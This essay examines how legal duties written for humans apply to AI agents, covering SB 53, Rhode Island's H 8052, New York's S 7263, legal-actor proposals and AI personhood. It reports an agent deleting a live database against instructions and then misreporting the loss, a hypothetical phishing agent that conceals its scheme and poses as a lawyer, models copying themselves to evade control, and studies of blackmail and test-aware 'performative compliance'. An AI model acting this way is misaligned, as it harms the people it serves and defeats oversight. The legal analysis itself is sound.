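# Where Treating an AI System as a Human for Legal Purposes Breaks Down

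## What the law assumes about the people it binds

A legal duty is a requirement to do something or to refrain from doing it, and a breach has legal consequences. Drivers must keep to the speed limit, for example, and shopkeepers must keep their premises safe for customers. Until now, these duties have applied to humans and to bodies that act through humans, such as companies and governments. Lawmakers and legal scholars have begun to propose that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should have the same duties, usually by asking what the law would require of a human who did the same thing. California and New York have already written a version of that comparison into law. Both states' laws on advanced AI, as Kolt notes in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), refer to AI conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

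Legal duties written for humans depend on facts about humans that drafters rarely write down, because those facts were true of everyone who could break the law. Few of these facts are true of AI systems, so a rule can fail when a court applies it to an AI system, even where its wording seems to fit.

### One lie about a used car

O'Reilly's *Basis of Legal Liability*, a chapter in a risk management textbook, sorts legal wrongs into crimes, breaches of contract and torts. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured party can sue. One act can be all three.

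Suppose a man advertises his used car as having done 60,000 miles. He knows it has done 140,000, because he wound the odometer back himself. The buyer pays £6,000 for a car that is worth £2,500 and would have been worth £7,000 if the advertisement had been true.

The crime is fraud. The law treats it as a wrong against society, so a public prosecutor brings the case and the aim is to punish. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, the prosecutor must show that the seller dishonestly made a false statement, knew it was or might be untrue, and meant to gain by it or cause a loss. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

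The tort is deceit, for which the buyer can sue for enough money to put them where they would have been if the seller had never lied. In England that means about £3,500, plus any costs that followed from the purchase. Deceit requires that the seller knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If he had instead bought the car with the odometer already wound back, and passed the figure on without checking the service records, the buyer might still have a claim in negligence, which means causing harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would have.

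The contract claim is simpler because it doesn't depend on what the seller knew or how carefully he checked. If the mileage was a term of the sale, he broke the contract by delivering a car that didn't match it. The buyer can claim the value of the promise, which here is the £4,500 difference in value between the car as advertised and the car delivered.

Suppose a neighbour watches a car seller wind back the odometer and keeps quiet, when a phone call would have saved the buyer thousands of pounds. In most legal systems, a bystander owes a stranger no duty to make that call. Harm alone is not a legal wrong, because the law must also have placed a duty on someone. *Duty of Care*, the New York City Bar Association's guide for the public, explains that where there is no duty, the injured person has no right to damages.

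### What the duty needs from the seller

None of these claims can succeed unless someone can find the seller. This is usually easy, because his name is on the registration papers and the buyer remembers his face. He has one body and one continuous life, so the man who took the money in March is the same defendant in June, and nobody has to prove it. Courts notice this assumption only when it fails. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on identifying AI systems, describes a Brazilian paternity dispute in which a DNA test could not tell identical twins apart and neither twin would admit to being the father. The court ordered both to pay child support.

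The lie also has to be the seller's own. If he had sent his nephew to sell the car, agency law could still make him responsible for what the nephew said, because he would be the principal, the person on whose behalf another acts, and the nephew would be his agent. But the nephew is also a human with legal duties of his own. A chimpanzee that tampered with the odometer would break no law. A New York appeals court held in 2014 that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites that ruling to support its broader claim that modern law always ultimately directs its commands at human beings.

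A human seller can tell the same lie to perhaps a dozen buyers before one complains. Police forces and small-claims courts developed to handle wrongs that occur at roughly that rate, and they can take months over each one. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts, which work slowly and after the fact, will not keep up with software that acts in seconds and across many organisations.

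The law also assumes that the defendant has a mind. The fraud charge depends on what he knew, and the negligence claim on what a careful person would have checked. Jurors can judge what he knew from ordinary evidence, such as the screwdriver in the garage or the service book he hid, because they know from their own lives what it is to know something and conceal it. Criminal codes grade the required state of mind, called the mental element or mens rea, from purpose down to negligence, and most of the grades depend on what was actually in the defendant's mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems.

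Last, the seller must have something to lose. A court can take his money. If he has too little to pay what the court orders, he is judgment-proof and a civil suit will not deter him much, but he can still lose his liberty and probably cares about his reputation in the neighbourhood. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list what keeps human officials within the law apart from formal rules: fear of prison, damage to reputation, the unpleasantness of litigation, and personal morality. An AI system that simply did what its principal wanted would lack many of these by default. Whether some substitute could deter it is disputed. Arbel and colleagues think any system with goals will respond to a sanction that interferes with those goals.

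The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made the best-known statement of this dependence on human facts in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He started from what *Opening Hart's Concept of Law* (1986) describes as truisms about humans and the world. For example, people can hurt one another, and they are similar enough in strength that nobody can dominate the rest for long, since even the strongest must sleep. If people grew impenetrable shells, a rule against violence would lose its most obvious reason. Hart used the truisms to explain why every workable legal system contains certain rules, such as those against killing and theft. The same reasoning extends to enforcement, since prison makes sense for a creature with one body and a limited number of years.

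### Models, instances and agents

A current AI system starts as a trained model, in practice a very large file of numbers that a company produces once and can then run as many times as its computers allow. Each running copy is called an instance and has its own task and memory. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, rather than only producing text for a person to read.

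Suppose two programmers in different cities open Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on the same morning. The same model may serve both, but each has a separate instance. One instance is repairing a payments page and the other is writing tests for a game, and neither has any record of the other's work. Each is operating as an AI agent because it can edit files and run commands on its user's computer. The number of agents can be much larger. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose developer advertises that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single complex task.

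Writers define "AI agent" differently. O'Keefe and colleagues reserve the term for systems that match a human expert at every task a person could do on a computer, though they expect that a statute would need a less demanding definition. Blycha and colleagues count any system that selects and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. Their definition includes drones, driverless cars and copies that agents make of themselves. Both definitions differ from the one in the law of agency, where an agent is someone, like the nephew who sells the car, who has agreed to act for a principal and owes that principal duties. An AI agent may not be an agent in this legal sense.

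AI agents already do things much like the car seller's lie. Arbel and colleagues describe a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to change nothing. It then falsely told the user that nobody could recover the data. Kolt gives the example of a start-up founder who has an AI agent pitch to investors, and asks whether the agent's glowing forecasts amount to fraudulent misrepresentation.

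### Three ways of treating an AI system as a human

Suppose the car's owner leaves the whole sale to an AI agent. Nobody tells it to lie, but it works out that low mileage sells, and it falsely advertises 60,000 miles. People who say the law should treat the agent "like a human" may mean quite different things.

Lawmakers may want to use a human-comparison test, which asks whether an AI agent's conduct would be unlawful if a human had done it. A human who wrote an advertisement knowing it was false would have committed fraud, so an agent that wrote the same advertisement would meet the test. The agent has no legal duties under such a rule, but the finding can trigger consequences for somebody else, such as a fine for the developer or a requirement to report the incident.

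Lawmakers could give an AI agent duties of its own. The law against fraud would then apply to the agent directly, and a court could find that the agent had broken it, much as it could find that a seller had. O'Keefe and colleagues propose this, and they call an entity a "legal actor" if it bears duties and its acts count as its own, whether or not it has any rights.

Another option is to make the agent a legal person, which can hold rights and duties in its own name. The agent could then own a car, sign the contract to sell it, and defend the buyer's lawsuit with money from its own bank account. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this idea. A company is a legal person because the law created it, and a court can dissolve it. A human being, or natural person, is a legal person whether or not any statute says so, and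 the law merely recognises the fact. Whether to set up something like a company around an AI system depends on what is useful to people, while whether to recognise the system as something like a natural person would depend on what kind of being it is and what it deserves.

A lawmaker can adopt any of these without the others. O'Keefe and colleagues, for example, want AI agents to have legal duties but expressly decline to argue for personhood.

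### Whose law?

Present law does not generally treat AI systems as people. It divides the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. Alexander and colleagues found that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has settled the question, and Utah passed a statute in 2024 to remove any doubt. When an object causes harm, courts look for a responsible person, such as the owner of a dog that bites. In litigation over crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, courts examined what the driver and the manufacturer had done. A suit that California filed on 16 November 2026, after alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, names the company, not the AI, as the defendant.

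The chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When the passenger sought the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay for negligent misrepresentation, the tort that also covers a seller who carelessly misdescribes a car.

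AI companies already give their systems instructions like "obey the law," but the law's duties belong to persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, compare such instructions to saying that "cows should follow the law," when no law applies to cows. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the law-grounding problem. Before anyone can judge whether an AI agent's act is legal, someone has to specify which duties apply to the agent and on what basis.

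Applying the same law to an AI system as to a human leaves open which human's duties it should have, because humans do not all have the same duties. In 1957 the English Court of Appeal found that a private seller who misstated the age of his car, relying on its papers, had made no binding promise about it. Eight years later the same court held a dealer to a false statement about a car's mileage, largely because the dealer was in a position to know. Either rule could apply to an AI agent that sells one car for a private owner, because its user is a private seller but the agent can search service records faster than any dealer.

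Some scholars think nobody needs to solve this problem. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School wrote in 2015 that the key question was how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when robots cause benefits or injuries. On that view, the people who build and use AI systems, who already have duties, should be the ones told to obey the law. This view fits current law and easily resolves the Air Canada case. It is harder to apply to the agent that lied about the car unprompted, because the owner may have been neither dishonest nor careless.

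Vicarious liability, which makes one party, typically an employer, liable for another's wrong, would not cover that owner. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and an agent with no duties cannot commit one. O'Keefe accepts that courts could close this gap by treating the act as if a human employee had done it, but that would itself change the law.

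## Rules that ask whether the same act would be unlawful if a human did it

Legislators in California, Rhode Island and New York have drafted rules that treat an AI system's act as if a human had done it. All three drafts hold a company or person behind the system responsible. California's became law, while the Rhode Island and New York bills, which went further, died in 2026.

One harmful act shows how the three differ. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent finds that the easiest way is to steal people's identities with phishing emails, which trick the reader into handing over passwords or money. It also hides what it is doing well enough that a careful user would not notice. Suppose this agent takes $400 from each of 1,000 people. When a victim hesitates, it opens a chat window, introduces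 itself as an attorney and gives advice about a refund.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises it as requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk and to report certain safety incidents. The Act applies to developers of "frontier models," general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

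AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes the human comparison in its definition of "catastrophic risk." It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of several listed things, such as acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human."

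The duties fall on the developer. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only large developers have to pay a penalty, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives as at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it. That is slightly too strong, since a large developer can break the law by ignoring its published plan,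 though it writes that plan itself.

The phishing agent's conduct fits the comparison well. It is theft by false pretense, which SB 53 names, and nobody was supervising it. But the agent took $400,000, and the threshold is more than $1 billion. The same scheme would have to defraud over 2.5 million people of $400 each before the developer had to report it.

For larger harms, the comparison has a gap, because SB 53 has no rule for deciding which state of mind to give the imagined human operator. Suppose a model running the controls of a chemical plant, with nobody watching, makes a series of changes that kill 60 people. If a human operator had made those changes in order to kill, that would be murder and the definition would apply. If the operator had been grossly careless, the crime would probably be involuntary manslaughter, which isn't on California's list. SB 1047, the broader bill that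 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have counted both, because it covered any crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Under SB 53, the developer will in practice usually be the first to decide on the state of mind, when it works out whether it has an incident to report.

### Rhode Island's H 8052

The Rhode Island General Assembly's H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would have let people injured by an AI system sue its developer for damages. Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced the bill in February 2026. Developers would have been strictly liable, "regardless of the degree of care they exercised." The victim would have to show that the system caused the injury through conduct that would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind."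 The victim would also have to show that neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the system intended the conduct or caused it by negligence. The bill excluded defamation claims.

Carson and Senator Victoria Gu had sponsored an earlier version in 2025. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), they argued that victims have little chance of compensation when a system does harm that its user neither wanted nor could have expected, because the user has done nothing wrong and the developer's negligence is hard to prove. The phishing victims are in this position. Weil, a law professor who helped design the 2025 bill, explains that the victims would have to identify a specific precaution the developer failed to take that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

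Under H 8052 the victims would probably win against the developer, because a human who sent those emails would have committed deceit, and the user gave an innocent instruction and could not have detected the result. If the user saw complaints from victims and ignored them, however, that negligence would partly cause any later thefts, and the developer would no longer be strictly liable for them. Those victims would have to recover from the user, who may be judgment-proof, or prove that the developer was negligent.

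Deceit depends on the defendant's state of mind, and many people doubt that an AI system has one. The bill therefore creates a rebuttable presumption. If a human who did something similar in similar circumstances would have had the required state of mind, the court must presume that the AI system had it too, unless the other side proves otherwise. The developer may not argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states. The conduct test covers both torts and crimes, but the presumption covers only torts, so a phishing victim would do better to allege deceit than the crime of identity theft.

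TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, urged the House Judiciary Committee to delete the presumption. The group argued that AI systems have no intent, knowledge or purpose and produce outputs from statistical patterns in their training data. It said that applying human mental standards to them would create "an unworkable legal fiction" and make intentional torts far easier to prove.

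This objection is fairly weak against the phishing agent. One can think that someone who loses $400 to a fake email should have the same remedy whoever wrote it, without believing that software has intentions. Weil (2025) bases the case for the bill on roughly this principle in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*. Courts already infer what a human defendant knew from what the defendant did.

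TechNet's point is stronger where AI systems fail in ways that people don't. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. A human assistant who invented decisions and quotations from them would almost certainly have known they were fake. A language model can produce a fake decision in much the same way it produces a real one. Rose (2026), a privacy campaigner who testified for H 8052, complained that AI systems make "mistakes humans are very unlikely to make." The presumption is most likely to supply the wrong state of mind for these mistakes. The developer could try to rebut it, but would have to show that the model didn't know the decisions were fake without arguing that models never know anything.

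The bill also gives developers two defences. A developer escapes liability if it proves that the system met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The developer also escapes liability if the injury came from a "capabilities failure," where the system performed worse than its user expected but a human who acted the same way would not have committed a tort or crime. TechNet called these defences narrow and pointed out that there is no settled human standard for a general-purpose model that does many jobs.

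The defences are broader than TechNet allowed in one respect. The capabilities defence adds almost nothing against a claim under the bill itself, because that claim already fails if the victim can't show that a human would have been at fault. But H 8052 makes both defences "absolute" and extends them to liability under the common law and existing statutes. The earlier bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), offered them only against the new strict liability. The 2026 version could therefore have taken away claims that victims already have.

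The 2025 bill, H 5224, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, along with versions built on them, and only injuries to people who were not using the system. H 8052 dropped both limits, so it would have applied to small developers too. Its drafting was careless in places. The defences still refer to a "covered model," which the new bill never defines.

Neither bill got out of committee. The House Judiciary Committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study in February 2025 and H 8052 on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). TechNet's letter is dated six days later. The committee never revived H 8052, and Castro (2026) listed it among the AI proposals that failed in that year's session in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*.

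### New York's S 7263

The first print of Senator Kristen Gonzalez's bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), barred chatbot operators from letting their chatbots give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice of a profession "if taken by a natural person." It covered law and many other professions, including medicine, engineering and psychology. Users could sue for their losses, and the operator could not avoid liability by telling them they were talking to a machine. Companies that only licensed the underlying technology to the operator were exempt.

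In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) argued that someone who impersonates a doctor and gives advice that makes a patient ill is criminally liable, and that the same standard should apply to a chatbot that claims a medical licence. A committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill in a January 2026 *Memorandum in Support*.

Critics replied that the text did not match this purpose. Oliver Roberts, a law lecturer and founder of an AI company, argued in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that even a chatbot that told users it was not a lawyer could expose its owner to a lawsuit if a court decided that its answers were "substantive." He expected companies to remove or restrict features that resemble legal help, which would most hurt people who struggle to afford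 a lawyer. Clark (2026), in *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*, reported that the Consumer Technology Association made a similar complaint about basic information. Gonzalez had said that chatbots could still give general information and advice if they did not present it as coming from a licensed professional, but the first print did not include that exception.

The New York State Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026. The amended version forbids a chatbot's operator to "knowingly permit" it to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a natural person. Operators are not liable if a user deliberately bypassed their safeguards. The amendment also replaced private lawsuits with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which the attorney general could seek.

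The first print would cover the phishing agent, which posed as an attorney. A human who did that without a licence would break New York law, so the victims could sue. The defendant would probably be the entrepreneur who deployed the agent, because the company that licensed the model is exempt. Rhode Island's bill would have held the developer liable instead of this innocent user. Under New York's amended print, the entrepreneur would probably escape liability too. The law would treat the entrepreneur as knowing that chatbots can't lawfully practise law, but liability would also require knowing about the impersonation, which the agent had hidden.

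The bill never reached a Senate floor vote. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists its last action as a return to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, the day the legislature adjourned. The Assembly's version stopped at its third reading. NYSAFP's *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026) reports that, because the session was the second of a two-year cycle, any bill that had not passed both houses died, and sponsors must reintroduce it under a new number.

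### What the comparison does well

A legislature that uses the comparison doesn't have to predict what AI systems will do. H 8052 doesn't mention phishing, but it covers the phishing agent because courts settled long ago what counts as deceit. It would also cover a scheme nobody has thought of yet, as long as a human who carried it out would be committing a tort. A jury can apply the test without expert evidence about how a model works, because the question is whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law.

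The alternative is to treat the AI system as a product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a model bill that would do this. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model "acted on its own" or seemed to have intent. This approach also avoids the dispute over machine minds, and it makes the company pay. But the victim usually has to show that the product was defective. In his testimony, Weil argued that courts judge a design defect by asking whether the maker could have made the product safer without giving up too much in price or performance, which in practice is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. The phishing victims would have to prove a defect in the model's design, whereas under the human comparison they would need to prove only what the agent did.

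### Where the comparison fails

The comparison works best for acts that are wrong whoever does them, such as theft. Legal advice is lawful from a member of the bar, but the same words may be a crime from anyone else. To decide whether a chatbot's answer would be illegal from a human, a court must first decide whether the imagined human has a licence. If so, nothing the chatbot says is unlicensed practice. If not, much of the tailored advice that people want from it is illegal, even if the advice is excellent. Roberts objected that New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice applies only to a "natural person," and that courts would have to pretend a machine was a human lawyer. But California's rule on murder and theft involves the same kind of pretence. The problem with S 7263 is that a licence depends on a person's training and standing, and an AI system has no such history for a court to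 compare.

Rhode Island has avoided the problem in mental health care with a law that can be applied without imagining a human therapist. Castro reports that the governor signed the law in 2026, and that it essentially bars AI from practising therapy and bars clinicians from handing therapeutic decisions to it.

Differences in ability also cause trouble. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that finds tumours no radiologist could see. The developer releases a careless update, and for a month the system performs only as well as an average radiologist. Some patients die of cancers that it would have caught the month before. Under H 8052 the developer has an absolute defence, because the system met the standard for humans who do the same job. That defence would also defeat an ordinary negligence suit over the update. A human standard is easy to meet for a system that is normally much better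 than humans. Driverless cars have already raised the question of how demanding the standard of care for machines should be.

Some acts have no human equivalent. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a separate kind of catastrophic risk, without asking whether the act would be unlawful if a human did it. This was a sensible choice. If a model copied itself onto an outside server, a court that had to find the human equivalent could compare it to an employee who quits, which is lawful, or to one who steals the company's most valuable file, which is a serious crime. The court would have no basis in the test for choosing between them.

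Comparing an AI system to a human also can't produce duties that make sense only for machines. Another Rhode Island law of 2026 requires companion chatbots, which people talk to for company, to remind users regularly that they are "not communicating with a human." New York enacted a companion chatbot law in October 2026, four months after S 7263 died. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law sets out a dozen definitions of "unsafe" features and prohibits them when a companion chatbot interacts with a child under 18.

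## Giving AI systems duties without making them legal persons

None of the three state drafts gives the AI system itself any duties. To bind the system directly, a legislature would have to decide its legal status. Almost everything that owes legal duties today is a legal person and has rights, so scholars spent decades asking whether an AI system should become a legal person too. O'Keefe and colleagues think an AI system can owe duties without becoming one.

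### Trustees and electronic persons

The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) whether an AI system could serve as a trustee. A trustee owns and manages property for another person's benefit, and owes that person duties of loyalty and care. Solum imagined a program taking over the job gradually. At first, a human trustee takes investment advice from the program. Later, the program makes all the decisions and the human only signs. Finally, someone setting up a trust sees no reason to pay a human and names the program as trustee.

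If a program broke its duties as trustee, it could not compensate the beneficiaries or be punished, and it might not cope with events that the trust's terms did not cover. Solum answered that the program could carry insurance, and that the terms could limit it to simple decisions and leave the rest to a human. Insurance would cover compensation but do little about punishment.

Solum also thought that whether something should be a legal person depends on which rights and duties it can and should have, and that these differ from one kind of entity to another. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can take apart and reassemble for AI systems. An AI trustee would need some rights, because a trustee must own the trust property and be able to sue anyone who takes it.

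In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people whom robots injure. Most were ordinary, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, but one was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons," responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament was worried about robots that learn to act in ways nobody could have foreseen, so that no human is at fault. The victims of the phishing agent face much the same problem.

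Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied later that year in *Of, for, and by the People*. They accepted that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person, but thought people would not be better off if it did this for robots. Companies would use electronic persons as shields against liability, and courts would struggle to hold the robots themselves to account. The paper cites the International Tin Council as a warning. Governments had set up the Council to stabilise the world price of tin, and it ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Because the Council was a legal person in its own right, the English courts refused to let its creditors recover the money from the governments behind it.

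The phishing agent could leave its victims in the same position. If it were an electronic person that had spent its takings on advertising and had $5,000 left, its 1,000 victims could sue it and recover $5 each. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the agent to have insurance, but it could require the same insurance from the developer without making the agent a person.

Companies already look for such shields, as Air Canada did when it tried to blame its chatbot. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Character.AI, a chatbot company, asked a Florida court to dismiss a mother's suit over the death of her fourteen-year-old son. The company argued that users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product-liability law did not apply because it was selling a service. In May 2025, the judge accepted neither argument. A statute that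 made chatbots legal persons might give companies a stronger argument.

The European Union dropped the idea of giving AI systems legal personality, and the European Parliament resolved in 2020 that they did not need it. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) treats the Commission's 2025 withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive as part of the same retreat. This is a stretch, because the directive would not have given AI systems any legal status. It would have made it easier for victims to prove a case against companies, so its withdrawal mainly helped those companies.

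### Separating duties from rights

The legal-actor proposal doesn't give an AI agent a bank account or limit anyone else's liability. O'Keefe and colleagues' argument for it starts from the fact that rights and duties do not always come together. For example, a newborn can inherit a house but cannot commit burglary. They also mention comatose patients, corpses, future generations and features of the environment. The law protects some interest in each, even though none can consider other people's rights and act accordingly.

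They reason that if something can hold rights without owing duties, something else could owe duties without holding rights. The examples alone do not prove this, since a newborn's rights work only because a parent or guardian can exercise them. But the logic of duties supports it. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in 1913 that one person's duty to another is the other person's right, seen from the opposite side. The car seller's duty not to lie is the buyer's right to an honest answer, and the seller can owe that duty without having any rights.

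O'Keefe and colleagues think an entity can owe duties only if its behaviour responds to legal reasoning, meaning that it can work out what the law requires and change what it does. They think existing AI systems can already do this to some degree, so they reject the view that an AI agent is only a tool. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its own blade, they think the law could reasonably require it to do so.

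An AI agent that runs a business would have to apply standards such as "reasonable" or "misleading" to situations its developer never considered. The developer can be responsible for how well the agent does this, but the standards still have to apply to the agent's own choices. One could object that the duty would still belong to the manufacturer, as it does when American law requires new cars to have airbags that detect a crash and inflate. That comparison works if the maker can specify in advance what the device should do.

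O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about a gap in the law, which they call "manifestly unjust." A bookkeeper who falsifies a company's accounts breaks the law, but an AI agent that replaces the bookkeeper has no legal duties at all. They would still make developers and users responsible for ensuring that their agents follow the law. Some duties depend on a state of mind, which they think courts could infer or impute.

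Few entities have ever owed duties without holding rights, and O'Keefe and colleagues admit in a footnote that the troubling historical example is enslaved people. Alabama's supreme court explained in 1861 that the law treated enslaved people as persons in criminal matters, because they were rational and could commit crimes, but as things in civil matters such as making a contract. O'Keefe and colleagues say they mention slave codes for completeness and reject them as a model.

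The footnote raises a harder problem than O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. They suppose that no entity has had legal duties without rights since abolition because humans are the only natural beings that respond to legal reasoning, and humans have rights. So the ability that would qualify an AI agent for duties has otherwise belonged only to beings that deserve rights. Their best defence is that an AI agent may have no interests of its own. Slavery was wrong because enslaved people had interests that the law ignored, and the proposal would be wrong for the same reason only if AI systems have interests too. They leave that question open, but they doubt that a society could withhold rights indefinitely from agents that had become important to its economy.

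### The Rabbi and the Golem

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life to serve him. Balkin used the story in a 2017 article to argue that people who criticise an algorithm are really criticising "the Rabbi, not the Golem", meaning the people who programmed it, chose its data and put it to use.

Balkin is right about most software. A bank that refuses loans with a biased program chose to use that program, and the law should deal with the bank. O'Keefe and colleagues would agree, since they blame the person who stabs someone, not the knife. They disagree with Balkin about what to do when the rabbi gave an innocent order. Balkin and Ian Ayres, also of Yale, have since argued that people should generally not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. A court that followed this principle could close the gap without giving the agent any duties.

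Holding the human liable for what an AI agent does would not help much where the law cannot easily reach that human. In the United States, governments and officials are often immune from suits for damages. Suppose an official tells an AI agent to read a critic's email without a warrant. A human investigator might refuse, partly for fear of prosecution. An agent that served its principal regardless of the law, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman," would read the email, and perhaps nobody would have to pay damages. Their case for giving agents legal duties is strongest here, because a duty built into the agent's design could stop the search when the threat of a lawsuit would not, provided the agent obeys it.

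Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal part of the proposal sound but doubts the technical part. Some bodies already bear duties without being legal persons. In Spain, investment funds, communities of property owners and unsettled estates can be sued or fined in their own names. Hernandez Delgado thinks an AI agent could join this category, with its own tax number and a separate pool of money or computing for paying fines. The British example is the authorised unit trust, an investment scheme that the financial regulator must approve in advance and can suspend.

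These precedents are less troubling than slavery, but they show less than Hernandez Delgado suggests. The owners of a Spanish apartment block meet and decide to comply with building rules, and a unit trust acts through its manager and trustee, so humans carry out the duties in both cases. These bodies also have assets set aside for them. They show that an entity can owe duties without being a legal person, but not that it can do so without anything resembling rights.

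The technical doubt is that an agent may only appear to follow the law. Hernandez Delgado cites Anthropic's 2025 experiments, in which AI agents used deception and blackmail without being told to, often despite explicit prohibitions. Other research found that models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to pass them. An agent could therefore obey the law during an evaluation and break it afterwards, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance." It could also learn to satisfy a law's wording while defeating its purpose. Teaching it the purpose would require the kind of moral judgment that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to rely on less by using law instead of values as the standard.

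Hernandez Delgado concludes that the idea is coherent as legal doctrine but depends on regulators being able to verify compliance, even when an agent has reason to hide what it is doing. This is a much higher standard than the law sets for humans. Nobody checks in advance that a car seller will be honest, partly because the seller knows that a court can punish dishonesty later. If an AI agent has nothing to lose, regulators have to rely more on checking.

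### Rights as a remedy and rights as a danger

Salib and Goldstein (2026) would solve this by giving AI systems something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that basic private-law rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, have to come before other regulation of highly capable AI systems. On this view, O'Keefe and colleagues have the order wrong, because a system that owns nothing has little reason to respect its duties.

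In *The Rights Monster* (2026), neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Future of Life Institute president Anthony Aguirre argue that giving AI systems almost any rights would be dangerous. They argue that an AI system would deserve the status of a natural person only if it had a unified, lasting consciousness that included feelings such as pleasure and pain. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, and that even a conscious one would probably lack a single lasting self, because AI systems increasingly work in swarms.

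*Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) opposes giving AI systems the kind of personhood that companies have, because it could lead to more and more rights. People easily see AI systems as human, and the systems, unlike companies, can argue for more rights themselves. Companies have also gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI that ran a company could use them all. If AI systems ever gained the right to vote, their votes would soon outweigh human votes because the systems are easy to copy.

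Companies have been legal persons for centuries and still cannot vote, which weakens the voting example. A slide from duties to rights is more plausible, and O'Keefe and colleagues partly concede it when they predict a strong temptation to give rights to agents that start with only duties. Several of Hoel and Aguirre's remedies would suit such agents. Hoel and Aguirre want humans to keep control of AI systems, the systems to be registered, and their decisions to be readable in court, so that nobody can use an AI to escape liability.

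Giving AI systems rights need not mean losing control of them. Hoel also argues that it must, because freedom from control is what rights are for. However, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) examines how US law balances one person's rights against another's safety, and concludes that it would allow a mandatory off-switch even for an AI system that counted as a natural person, provided that regular reviews took place and that switching it off was reversible. The operator would have to store the trained model and its current state, and permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

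### State bans on AI personhood

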